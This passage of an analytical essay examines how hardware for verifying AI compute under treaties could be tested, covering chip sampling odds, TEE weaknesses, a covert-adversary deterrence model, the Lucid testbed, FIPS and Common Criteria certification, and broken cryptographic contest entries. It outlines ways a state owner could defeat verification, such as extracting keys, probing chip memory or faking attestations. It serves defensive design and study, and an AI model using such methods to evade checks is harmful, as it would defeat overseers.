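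A subtler change alters only the chemical treatment of the silicon, as researchers did in a demonstration that Cankaya cites. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, detected changes of this type with an electron microscope on a chip built for the purpose, so Cankaya overstates the difficulty in calling them nearly impossible to detect even with that instrument. The remaining obstacle is the cost of imaging a whole chip to this standard, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to be extremely high. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A combination of techniques might do better.

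Because close inspection destroys the chip, the inspector can examine only a sample. If someone has altered a fraction *p* of the chips and the inspector picks *k* at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Gloria Z gives an idea of what fraction would matter. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, 1 per cent of the computing power would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from MIRI, in about 100 days. If a cheater altered 100 chips, the inspector would have to destroy about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of picking an altered one. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million, which two governments could afford. But if the cheater needed to alter only ten chips, a sample of 300 would have only about a one in four chance of including one. In either case, the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration.

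Methods that leave the chip intact would avoid this problem. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) introduced a way to examine chips with infrared light while still mounted in a finished product. Dorschel and colleagues caution that infrared imaging has so far had limited resolution, so it seems better suited to spotting a substituted chip than a few changed cells.

### The owner as attacker

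Chipmakers developed TEEs mainly to protect cloud customers from hostile software, including software run by the cloud company's own administrators. Locked cages and cameras deter employees from tampering with the hardware. In AI compute verification, the party that might cheat owns those cages and cameras, and Gloria Z thinks physically extracting keys would be among the easier attacks for a party to a treaty.

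*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines the H100's confidential computing mode, which extends a TEE from the main processor to the AI chip. Nvidia assumes that an attacker may reach the machine and tap the link between the processor and the chip. It considers it highly impractical to open the chip package and probe the connections to the memory inside, so it does not try to defend against that attack and leaves data in that memory unencrypted. That is a sensible choice for a bank that rents AI chips from a cloud company, but a government that owns thousands of them and has its own laboratories might find the attack quite practical.

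Cankaya adds that a state can buy or build a replica of the whole verification system, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that have proved reliable. Ciphers partly share this problem, since an intelligence agency can study AES for decades and publish nothing. But physical attacks often destroy the device or leave marks, and an attacker with many replicas can keep practising until the attacks do neither. A contest that gives each team two or three samples would understate what such an attacker could do.

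### Nvidia's closed design

Gu and colleagues also struggled to work out how Nvidia's system works. Nvidia has published no full specification, and only the kernel module, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, is open source. The researchers modified that module to observe messages, searched patents and conference talks for hints, and offered "well-reasoned speculations" about the rest. Nvidia's patents indicate that one component produces the chip's attestation reports, but a presentation points to another, and the researchers could not tell which was right. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a version of the study for a 2026 conference, describes the system as "proprietary and highly complex". Entrants in a public contest to break it would spend much of their time on reverse engineering, and if they failed, nobody could tell whether the design was secure or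 just hard to figure out.

This objection applies more to how Nvidia does business than to silicon. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open chip designs until companies began to back projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, some of whose designs are already in commercial products. Gloria Z compares them to encryption algorithms and the Linux kernel, which became public goods because parties who distrust one another all depended on them. On this view, the many known weaknesses of TEEs look fixable, and years of red-teaming could build confidence.

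Even if a chip's design were open, its maker would still hold the key that certifies it. Anyone who obtained that key, by theft or by government order, could produce valid attestations without having a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Having several independent parties certify each chip would spread the risk. But no contest can show whether a company has kept its keys safe or will refuse its own government's demands.

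### Flaws that nobody can patch

Makers have patched several weaknesses in deployed TEEs through software or firmware updates, and auditors can then refuse attestations from machines that still run the old version. This doesn't work for a flaw in the circuits themselves, and the fallback could be drastic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would require owners to power off chips if the verifying body could not get enough assurance about how they were being used. Inspectors or other approved checks would make sure the chips stayed off.

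An owner would resist switching off a billion dollars' worth of hardware because a contestant had found a break. The contest's referee would come under pressure to call the break minor. NIST never faced that pressure over a candidate cipher, because nobody depended on it yet. This is a good reason to hold the contest before deployment, and another reason to prefer add-on equipment, which owners can replace without touching the AI chips.

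### A system without shared chips

Cankaya's own answer is to stop looking for a processor that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build trusted electronics for thirty years and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The guarantee processor at the centre of flexHEG would have to do better. Cankaya proposes that each side rely only on its own machines and check everything the other side's machines send out. The scheme works as follows:

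1. Network taps on the cables out of an isolated group of AI machines compute hashes of the traffic.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter in the fibre gives the prover a copy of the same signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked out.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into a sealed-off group of computers inside its own data centre.
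5. At least three computer systems there, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, rerun the work and check it against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

Rerunning AI work takes fast chips, which are too complicated to trust. A small, simple device therefore sends the fast chip the inputs but not the answer that the prover claimed. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip can't produce a match unless it does the computation.

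Both sides then need to be able to inspect only physical parts such as enclosures, one-way optical links and fibre splitters, the simplest of which are strands of glass fused together. The taps need so little logic that their owner might be able to prove it correct mathematically. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed a similar gateway device, expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. For personal devices, Huang also simplified the hardware, with a keyboard that users can inspect by holding it up to the light and a chip that they configure after purchase. Because users can randomise where each function sits on that chip, a saboteur at the factory can't know which part to alter.

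A competition could examine the logic of the taps as well as the protocols. Cankaya relies on public attack, expecting a cheater to need "an exploit that open red-teaming efforts have not found". Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) have already run a contest over chip layouts, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four competing teams, 23 designers in all, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert malicious circuits. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The attackers were a chosen group, and the exercise tested only designs because no factory made the chips, but the organisers released the layouts, attacks and defences for others to build on.

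Removing trusted chips makes the design rely heavily on physical security. Cankaya assumes that sensors and perhaps guards watch the building continuously, and that no hidden cable or radio bypasses the taps. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee an unguarded device against tampering by a highly capable adversary. The computers in the sealed room are still complicated, and the three systems protect against sabotage only if they don't share a weakness. As of the 2026 draft, nobody had built the complete system, and Cankaya lists engineering validation and red-teaming among the remaining work.

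### The covert adversary

Even a well-guarded system of simple parts may have flaws that a state could find. How much those flaws matter depends on what the state would lose if it were caught cheating. Aumann and Lindell's 2007 paper, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties who compute something together without trusting one another. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheater will do anything. Aumann and Lindell defined a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, and thought this described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy.

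Their definition uses a *deterrence factor* ε, between 0 and 1. A protocol meets the standard if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the second party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy. If the first party tampers with one copy, it has an even chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. If it prepares ten copies and the second party opens nine, ε rises to 9/10. A party that cheats undetected gets everything it wanted, but the protocol needs far less computing than protocols that rule out cheating altogether.

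Cankaya applies the idea to AI compute verification. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

(probability of detection) × (cost of being caught) > expected gain

A prover that wants to hide a training run must also escape detection every time it falsifies a report. If it has to do so daily for 90 days, with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure each day, its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent. A device that misses 19 out of 20 attempts could therefore be good enough here, though that failure rate would be unacceptable by the standards of AES.

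The calculation fails if the daily risks are not independent, which is why secret rehearsal matters. A cheater who has perfected a way to copy a signing key runs much the same small risk on day 90 as on day one, and may run almost none. The best protection is a check that the cheater cannot rehearse. In Cankaya's system, the prover commits to its records through the hashes before the verifier chooses which ones to examine, so a cheater who has practised against the equipment still can't know which records will be picked. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were misreported, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, however many records there are.

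The model also suggests different rules for a contest. In a cipher competition, attackers can fail a thousand times without penalty and win on the next attempt. In a contest to break a verification system, the organiser should record how often the failed attempts would have raised an alarm, because an attack that works only after setting off twenty alarms is no use to a covert cheater.

Not everyone is a covert adversary. A state that expects a decisive advantage from one training run may accept being caught afterwards. A shell company set up to smuggle a single batch of chips has little reputation to lose, so the covert-adversary model is less reassuring for export controls than for a treaty. It is also less reassuring for a prover worried about a spying verifier, since a leak of even a few bits from the sealed room could matter, in Cankaya's view.

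Deterrence also requires that an alarm lead to blame. Aumann and Lindell require their protocol to accuse a party only if it cheated, and *Calling Out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, extends the idea by giving the honest party a certificate that would convince a judge. Hardware can't easily offer such proof. Cankaya notes that a hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. As with gaps in a usage report, the parties can neither excuse every mismatch nor punish every one. Cankaya therefore wants tests that establish how often false alarms occur and why, and a procedure agreed in advance for investigating them. A contest organiser could collect some of that evidence by running each candidate for several months without attacks and publishing every alarm.

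## The case for appointed testers and laboratory certification

An outsider who attacks two or three sample chips without internal documents is in a much worse position than a government that owns thousands. An organiser can choose a few experts instead of admitting more attackers, and give them what such a government might eventually obtain: source code, circuit diagrams, spare units to destroy and time with the engineers. Gu and colleagues had to piece together Nvidia's design from patents and conference talks. A team under contract could have asked Nvidia about the design and spent that time on attacks.

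Some targets also don't suit an open competition. A working verification system consists of chips, monitors, cables, seals and procedures in a guarded building, with customers' data passing through it, and no operator will admit everyone who accepts the competition's rules. A contract can oblige appointed testers to keep an unpatchable flaw in the circuits secret while the parties decide what to do. It is harder to ask this of contestants, because many enter to publish their findings.

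### Two servers in a European research institute

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a 2026 announcement from Lucid, describes such a plan. Lucid is a startup that develops location checks and power monitoring for AI chips. Over 18 months, it will fit its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The equipment must support claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded.

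A small control board starts before the rest of the server and checks the firmware of the other parts. It also gives the server an identity that auditors can match to a physical location, and signs the power readings. TEEs in the main processors and the AI chips attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter control incoming and outgoing traffic and record measurements of it, but not its contents. A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed *job manifest*, the operator's declaration of the work, and issues a receipt linked to the earlier ones so that auditors could detect a missing receipt. A cheater who fooled the TEEs would still have to make the power and network measurements consistent with the manifest.

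Lucid considers separating the builder from the tester one of the project's main contributions. The company builds and repairs the system, while the institute writes the test plan without showing it to the company beforehand. The planned attacks include swapping firmware, faking attestations and power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. The two sides agree on the terms of publication before testing starts, and the company promises that negative results will be published too. In an ordinary red-team contract, by contrast, the client decides afterwards what to release.

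The institute also operates the cluster, so its red team starts with the access a dishonest owner would have, including access to the building. However, the announcement does not name the institute or reproduce the publication terms, and a government that funds the institute might want an exception to those terms for sensitive findings. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post published later in 2026 by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the testbed as already operating. Neither the announcement nor the post reports results.

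### What passing would prove

The project has four acceptance targets. The system should estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmark figures. It should detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above the approved limits. The company should fix every vulnerability rated High or Critical found during the test cycle.

A ten per cent margin is reasonable for a prototype but loose for a treaty. On the 1,000-chip cluster described earlier, an owner who kept every reading just inside that margin could hide 72,000 chip-hours a month, the output of 100 chips. Random errors would mostly cancel out over a month, so the main danger is an owner who can push the readings in one direction. A comparison with benchmarks can't rule that out, because nobody who runs a benchmark is trying to fool the meter. The red team's attacks on the power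 readings should be more informative.

The detection targets have no required success rate. Suppose the red team secretly moved a server 20 times and the system detected every move. A system that missed 14 per cent of moves would still have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 20, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the result can't exclude a miss rate of that size with much confidence. That might be good enough against a covert adversary who has to cheat every day, but it is more worrying if a smuggler only needs to move the chips once.

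The repair target depends on a severity scale that security teams developed for ordinary computer systems. Version 3.1 of the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives a lower score to flaws that an attacker can exploit only with physical access. Such a flaw can give the attacker complete control of the component and still score 6.8 out of 10, which counts as Medium. That makes sense for a bank, whose attackers mostly work over a network. In AI compute verification, the owner always has physical access, so the institute would need to adapt the scale. Otherwise, the company could meet its target while leaving some of the most relevant flaws in place.

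Lucid acknowledges the project's limits, writing that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The project uses sixteen chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to scale the design to 100,000. The hardest parts are the number of devices needed on the network cables and making sure each is installed properly. The system can't find chips that the owner never declared, and it measures and limits side channels without eliminating them.

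### How little of the field anyone has attacked

Lucid cites the Verification SITREP, Amodo's status report on the technology, to explain why the testbed is needed. The report focuses on *recomputation*, in which the verifier has a sample of the declared work rerun and compares the results. According to Lucid, Amodo finds significant progress on the algorithms but grades most of the other work needed for a working system as not on track, including the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the installation of network taps, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

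Both firms would benefit if funders took these grades seriously. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system and presents the Lucid testbed alongside it, so the assessment is not independent. But the grades are unflattering to Amodo's own line of work, and others broadly agree with them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says many of the approaches discussed there are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

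A mistake in one of Amodo's own analyses shows what builders can miss. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove that a machine's memory holds no hidden data. The prover fills the memory with values computed from a number the verifier supplies, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. The prover must answer faster than it could recompute the values, so it can pass only if it has stored them, which leaves no room for other data.

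Amodo measured its main processor at 40.9 million hash calculations a second, or about 40,900 in the one millisecond it assumed for an answer. It designed the scheme so that recomputing a value from this part of the memory would take at least 65,536 calculations. The first version of the post left out part of the requirement that every stored value must be hard to recompute, and it gave the wrong wipe times, so Amodo published a correction. With the full requirement in place, Amodo estimates that wiping the memory of one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours.

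A careful reader could have caught that mistake in the published text. But someone needs access to the machine to find out whether a prover could use a faster processor than the one Amodo measured, or hide data in the small part of memory that the wipe doesn't cover.

### How NIST checks products that use AES

Certification is a more standardised way to appoint testers, and most of the world's cryptographic hardware has been through some form of it. NIST runs two checks on products that use AES. The simpler one verifies only that the product computes the cipher correctly. A server sends test inputs, an accredited laboratory runs them through the product, and the server compares the answers with the correct ones. In one test the product performs 100,000 encryptions, feeding each result into the next, so a single error corrupts every later result.

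The check is good at catching honest mistakes, but it would almost never catch a product deliberately built to misbehave on one particular 128-bit block, because the chance that 100,000 random inputs include that block is about 3 in 10³⁴. A product can also pass the check by giving all the right answers while leaking its key through its power use.

The other check covers the whole *cryptographic module*, the part of a device that holds keys and uses them. The standard is FIPS 140-3, which NIST issued in 2019 and which follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. It has eleven areas of requirements, among them the module's interfaces, its firmware, how it handles keys and how it tests itself. A module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these. The physical requirements rise as follows:

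| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show interference |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; the module erases its secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | The module detects penetration from any direction and erases its secrets; it also guards against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The maker chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, and also pays NIST a fee. The laboratory reads the design documents and source code, tests samples and writes a report. NIST and its Canadian partner review the report. They publish a certificate and the maker's description of the module, but the laboratory's full report stays private.

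The certificate would not show whether the AI chip around the module reports its work accurately, because FIPS 140-3 has no requirement about that. It also would not show whether the maker kept copies of the keys it put into the chips, or whether later chips match the samples. When the standard took effect, NIST had approved no tests for side-channel resistance, so makers could only describe such protections as extras. The certificate also applies only to a particular version, so patched firmware needs its own review. NIST has a shorter procedure for security fixes, but an owner may still have to choose for a while between the certified version and the patched one.

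### Common Criteria and the assumptions behind a certificate

Governments outside North America rely more on Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products of all kinds. The maker first writes a *security target*, which lists what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. Makers often start from a template that a government or industry group has agreed on. An accredited laboratory, again usually paid by the maker, evaluates the product against the security target, and a national authority issues the certificate.

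The evaluation has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests the product's functions from the outside. At EAL4 it also studies the design and source code, and at EAL7 the maker has to supply a formal mathematical description of the design. A higher level means the product was examined more thoroughly, which doesn't imply that it has more protections. The laboratory also tries to break the product, and rates each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The organiser of a verification contest could use the same scale, since an attack that takes a week and cheap tools matters more than one that takes a year in a national laboratory.

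The usefulness of a certificate depends on the assumptions behind the evaluation. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, against a template meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The laboratory may have done its job perfectly, but buyers could learn little from the certificate about how secure Windows was on the open internet. The same could happen with AI chips. A laboratory could accept Nvidia's assumption that opening the H100's package is impractical, find no fault, and issue a certificate that is correct but of little use to a verifier whose adversary is a state.

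### Certified chips with weak keys

Certification has also failed to catch a serious flaw. In October 2017, Matúš Nemec, Petr Švenda and colleagues showed that Infineon chips had been producing weak RSA keys since at least 2012. An attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the device. For the commonly used 2,048-bit keys, the researchers estimated that this would take $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing in the worst case. The affected products included identity cards and the security chips that many computers use for attestation. Some had been certified under both FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and Common Criteria at EAL5+.

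The researchers had warned Infineon eight months before they published. Infineon replaced the faulty software, other companies issued updates, and Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders renewed them. Infineon said that Germany's information security office had certified the function, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification.

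The people who found the flaw had not been hired to test Infineon's product, and they worked only from keys, without the evaluators' access to its confidential design. They were comparing more than 60 million keys from many libraries and smart cards when they noticed that Infineon's looked odd. An evaluator with a fixed list of tests and a single client would have had little reason to make that comparison.

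In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, reported a side-channel flaw in another part of Infineon's software. By his count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. An attacker needed physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment. Yubico, whose security keys contained an affected chip, switched to its own software in newer models but could not update the keys it had already sold.

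These cases are strong evidence against relying on a certificate alone, but they don't show how often certification fails. Laboratories also find flaws that makers fix before the certificate is issued. A fair comparison would have to count the serious flaws that laboratories caught as well as those they missed, which is impossible because the reports are confidential.

### Standards for AI hardware

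Some researchers would keep certification but change what it requires. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that standards similar to FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4 could add side-channel protections and requirements specific to high-performance chips. They also propose routine audits against such standards to further reassure governments and operators.

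How strict the standard should be depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues use three adversarial settings from earlier work by Onni Aarne and others. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial sums but still don't want to be caught. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out. The tamper evidence that Level 2 requires can deter an owner who fears discovery, if somebody inspects the seals. It does little against an openly adversarial owner, so the device has to resist the attack or erase its keys in time, as at Levels 3 and 4.

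Existing certificates don't transfer easily to this use. Much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while still keeping attackers out. O'Gara and colleagues want rigorous tests of components already on the market, including TEEs, because their makers designed them for different threats and using them for verification would make them much more attractive targets. They expect this work to be difficult without the chipmakers' cooperation and suggest starting with reprogrammable chips instead.

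They also warn about false alarms, which a laboratory testing a few samples would probably miss. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have almost three false alarms a day. If each alarm erased a key, it would put a chip out of service. Only a long trial on many machines would reveal such a rate, which is a good reason to run pilots.

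Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for pilots, investment and red-teaming in their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They expect owners to be able to get around most technical verification until there is substantial progress on many open problems. For each layer of the system, from the verifier's software down to the circuits, they want designers to disclose the relevant parts, inspectors to confirm that the product matches what was disclosed, testers to search it thoroughly for vulnerabilities, and someone to fix or work around what the testers find. They name companies, intelligence agencies and a NIST contest as possible red teams, so they evidently consider deep access and open invitations compatible.

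### Few eyes, one client, private reports

The obvious objection to appointed testers is that there are so few of them, but an open call would not necessarily bring many more. The field is "still tiny" and short of talent and money, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an online post reporting discussions among people working on verification. The field can grow, however. The AViD workshop drew over 100 people, more than the 73 at NIST's first AES workshop, although AViD covered a much wider range of subjects.

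Having many testers doesn't guarantee that anyone looks in the right place. Baker and colleagues point out that people have scrutinised Linux for decades and still found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years. They would rather give testers less code to read. A *hypervisor*, the software that keeps programs on a shared machine apart, can have tens of thousands of lines of code instead of millions, few enough for a small team to read in full. One security expert they interviewed thought an existing open-source hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing. But the Infineon flaws were not hidden among millions of lines, so even a short program needs readers who ask questions that aren't on the laboratory's list.

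Dependence on the client seems to me-too products a minor worry, but it matters more here.

The maker of a security key chooses and pays the laboratory that tests it, so the laboratory may be lenient to keep the customer. Few buyers ask about this, but a government that relies on a rival's chips will. Accreditation and official review limit the problem, since a laboratory that passes bad products can lose its licence. But both sides would have to trust the accrediting body, and which neutral body they might accept is a separate problem. Until they agree on one, each side could appoint its own red team, with equal access for both. If the verifier's own experts had every chance to break a system and failed, the verifier would not have to rely on the owner's word that it is secure.

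Private reports are the hardest of these weaknesses to excuse, because Clipper's reviewers were right about the cipher but persuaded almost nobody. Secrecy can be justified for a time, for instance while owners replace a part that can't be patched. Testers could publish a hash of their report on the day they deliver it and the full text by a fixed date. Anyone could then confirm that the client had not altered the report, and people would notice if it was not published on time.

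A laboratory also needs a written standard to certify against, and AI compute verification does not yet seem to have one. The agenda of the May meeting, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), still listed as an open question which benchmarks and red-teaming frameworks the field needs. A standard written now would largely reflect guesses about how owners will cheat. Cankaya hopes that critics will improve the design "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. On that schedule, the public would examine the documents while changes are still easy to make, and an appointed team would then attack the installed system. Whoever writes the standard could then base its checklist on attacks that had worked.

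## What it shows when a candidate survives public attack

Suppose that after three years nobody has broken the contest's winning design. Advocates of open competition would call that good evidence that the design is sound, while sceptics and those who prefer appointed testers would doubt that the attackers had enough access. These groups disagree about how likely the attackers were to find a flaw if there was one.

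### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a verification system. Suppose a new design has an even chance of containing a serious flaw, so that 100 of every 200 designs are flawed. A contest that finds 95 per cent of such flaws would eliminate 95 of the flawed designs, and the other five would survive along with the 100 sound ones. The chance that a given survivor is flawed would then be 5/105, or about 5 per cent.

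More generally, let *p* be the chance of a flaw beforehand and *d* the chance that the contest would find it. If the contest never reports a false break, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at one half, three contests of different quality give these results:

| Chance that the contest finds a flaw | Flawed survivors | All survivors | Chance that a survivor is flawed |
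|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| 60% | 40 | 140 | 29% |
| 10% | 90 | 190 | 47% |

The organisers of all three contests would announce that nobody had broken the design. In the first contest, that result would be very reassuring. In the last, the verifier would learn almost nothing, because the estimated chance of a flaw would fall only from 50 per cent to 47.

Most verification systems have several parts, and attackers may search some of them much more thoroughly than others. Suppose a system has a protocol and a sealed enclosure, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the protocol has a flaw, a contest has a 95 per cent chance of finding it, because anyone can read the specification. If the enclosure has one, the chance is only 10 per cent. Before the contest, the chance of at least one flaw in the system is 75 per cent. If the contest finds none, that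 chance is still about 50 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk is in the enclosure. An organiser should therefore report results for each part instead of declaring the whole system unbroken.

A second contest helps if its attackers look in different places from the first group. If each contest would find an existing flaw 60 times in 100 and the two are independent, surviving the second reduces the chance of a remaining flaw from about 29 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the second group reads the same papers and tries the same attacks, the chance stays close to 29 per cent.

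An organiser can try to measure *d* by planting flaws. Puschner and colleagues did this with their altered chip drawings, and their inspectors' detection rate was 92.5 per cent. A contest could include a few decoy designs with deliberate weaknesses and publish how many the attackers found. This would be better than guessing, though it would only measure how well attackers find the kinds of flaw the organiser can think of, and the decoys would take up some of their time.

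### What earlier competitions missed

Bernstein's 2024 survey looks at the risk of choosing a flawed winner in much the same way. He asks what share of proposals cryptographers publicly break within 36 months, and what share they will break eventually. If a competition picks at random from the designs that survive 36 months, the chance that its winner is breakable is

(share broken eventually − share broken within 36 months) / (1 − share broken within 36 months)

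This is the earlier formula in a different form. Bernstein imagines 1,000 proposals, of which cryptographers break 100 in the first 36 months and another ten over the next twelve years. The chance that the winner is breakable would then be at least 0.01/0.9, or a little over 1 per cent. He finds it odd that cryptographers worry about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of a user picking a weak key but seem much less worried about this risk.

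Nobody has collected the data to replace the hypothetical numbers, but the survey gives some idea of how candidates have fared. Cryptographers broke five of the 15 AES candidates within a year. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, chose eight winners in 2008 and removed one of them, F-FCSR, five months later because of a very efficient attack. CAESAR, the competition that Bernstein organised for ciphers that also detect altered messages, took six years from announcement to result. In the 43 months after it ended, no problems with any of its winners became public.

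The AES competition also missed the timing attacks that later affected software implementations of the cipher. Extra rounds would not have helped, because these attacks work against any number of rounds. A security margin protects against improvements in the kinds of attack used to measure it, and AES had no measured margin against timing attacks.

The number of people who can do this work and are willing to do it in public is also limited. A competition attracts some of them, but it also creates designs that would not otherwise exist, so each design may get no more attention than it would have without the competition. European experts who commented on AES at the time called the security analysis of the five finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES.

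eSTREAM tried to direct this effort. In its second phase it had 27 designs and asked cryptanalysts to concentrate on ten of them. F-FCSR was not among the ten. It won a place in the final selection anyway, and then it broke. Perhaps extra attention would have exposed the flaw sooner, though one case can't show that.

Before CAESAR began, cryptographers also discussed a competition for secure sessions, the complete protocols that two computers use to communicate privately. Some feared that this would be too big a jump and need too much new analysis. A competition for a complete AI compute verification system would be a far bigger jump, which is another reason to begin with one small component or protocol.

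Bernstein also criticizes how competitions reward speed. Designers who add a generous safety margin make their entries slower and risk losing. NIST's only complaints about Serpent, an AES finalist with 32 rounds, concerned its performance. Bernstein estimates that Serpent needs only 12 rounds to resist known attacks at the 128-bit level, which takes about 75 bit operations per bit of text, while Rijndael needs 8 rounds and about 160 operations. Serpent would have looked much faster in a comparison with equal safety margins. Bernstein had an interest in this question, because eSTREAM chose a 12-round version of his own cipher, Salsa20, although he had recommended 20 rounds.

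Entrants in a verification contest would feel similar pressure, since every check uses computing time that the owner could sell. In Bernstein's remedy, the organiser first finds the most efficient family of designs that meets the security requirement, and users then adopt the strongest version that runs fast enough for them. To apply this to usage reports, the parties might agree to spend 1 per cent of computing time on checks and choose the design that makes cheating hardest within that limit.

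### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

The best-known cases of NIST candidates being broken late came in its search for *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attack by future quantum computers. Designers submitted their entries by November 2017, and by 2020 NIST had narrowed the field to 15, including seven finalists.

Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, was one of those finalists. Its designers had published it in 2005, and NIST had been reviewing it for just over four years when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM Research, broke it in February 2022. For the smallest parameters in the second-round submission, his attack recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of the selections it announced that July.

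SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, survived a little longer. It was based on a 2011 design, and Google and Cloudflare had used it in a large experiment. One of its advocates described the underlying method as "a decade unscathed". On 5 July 2022, NIST chose SIKE as one of four designs to study further and called it attractive because of its small keys. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers had meant the largest version to be as hard to break as a 256-bit cipher, but other researchers soon reduced the time needed to break it to 11 seconds. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and said nobody should use it.

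An AI model found the third late break. HAWK is a signature scheme by an international team that includes Léo Ducas (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It had entered a second NIST contest, which began with a 2022 call for more signature schemes, and had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at list prices. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this type of cryptography.

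For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) puts the running time at about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-256 was only a challenge version for attackers to try, and the larger versions remained impractical to break. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its claimed strength, which would have removed much of its appeal. No product relied on HAWK, and Anthropic had warned its designers in June. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that they confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

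An organiser should ask contestants to report both the cost of finding an attack and the cost of running it, because an owner who wants to cheat has to pay for the search only once and can then repeat the attack cheaply. For HAWK, the search cost about $100,000, and the attack on the small version took a few hours on one server. For Rainbow and SIKE, only the running times are on record, because nobody estimated the cost of the years of expert work behind the attacks.

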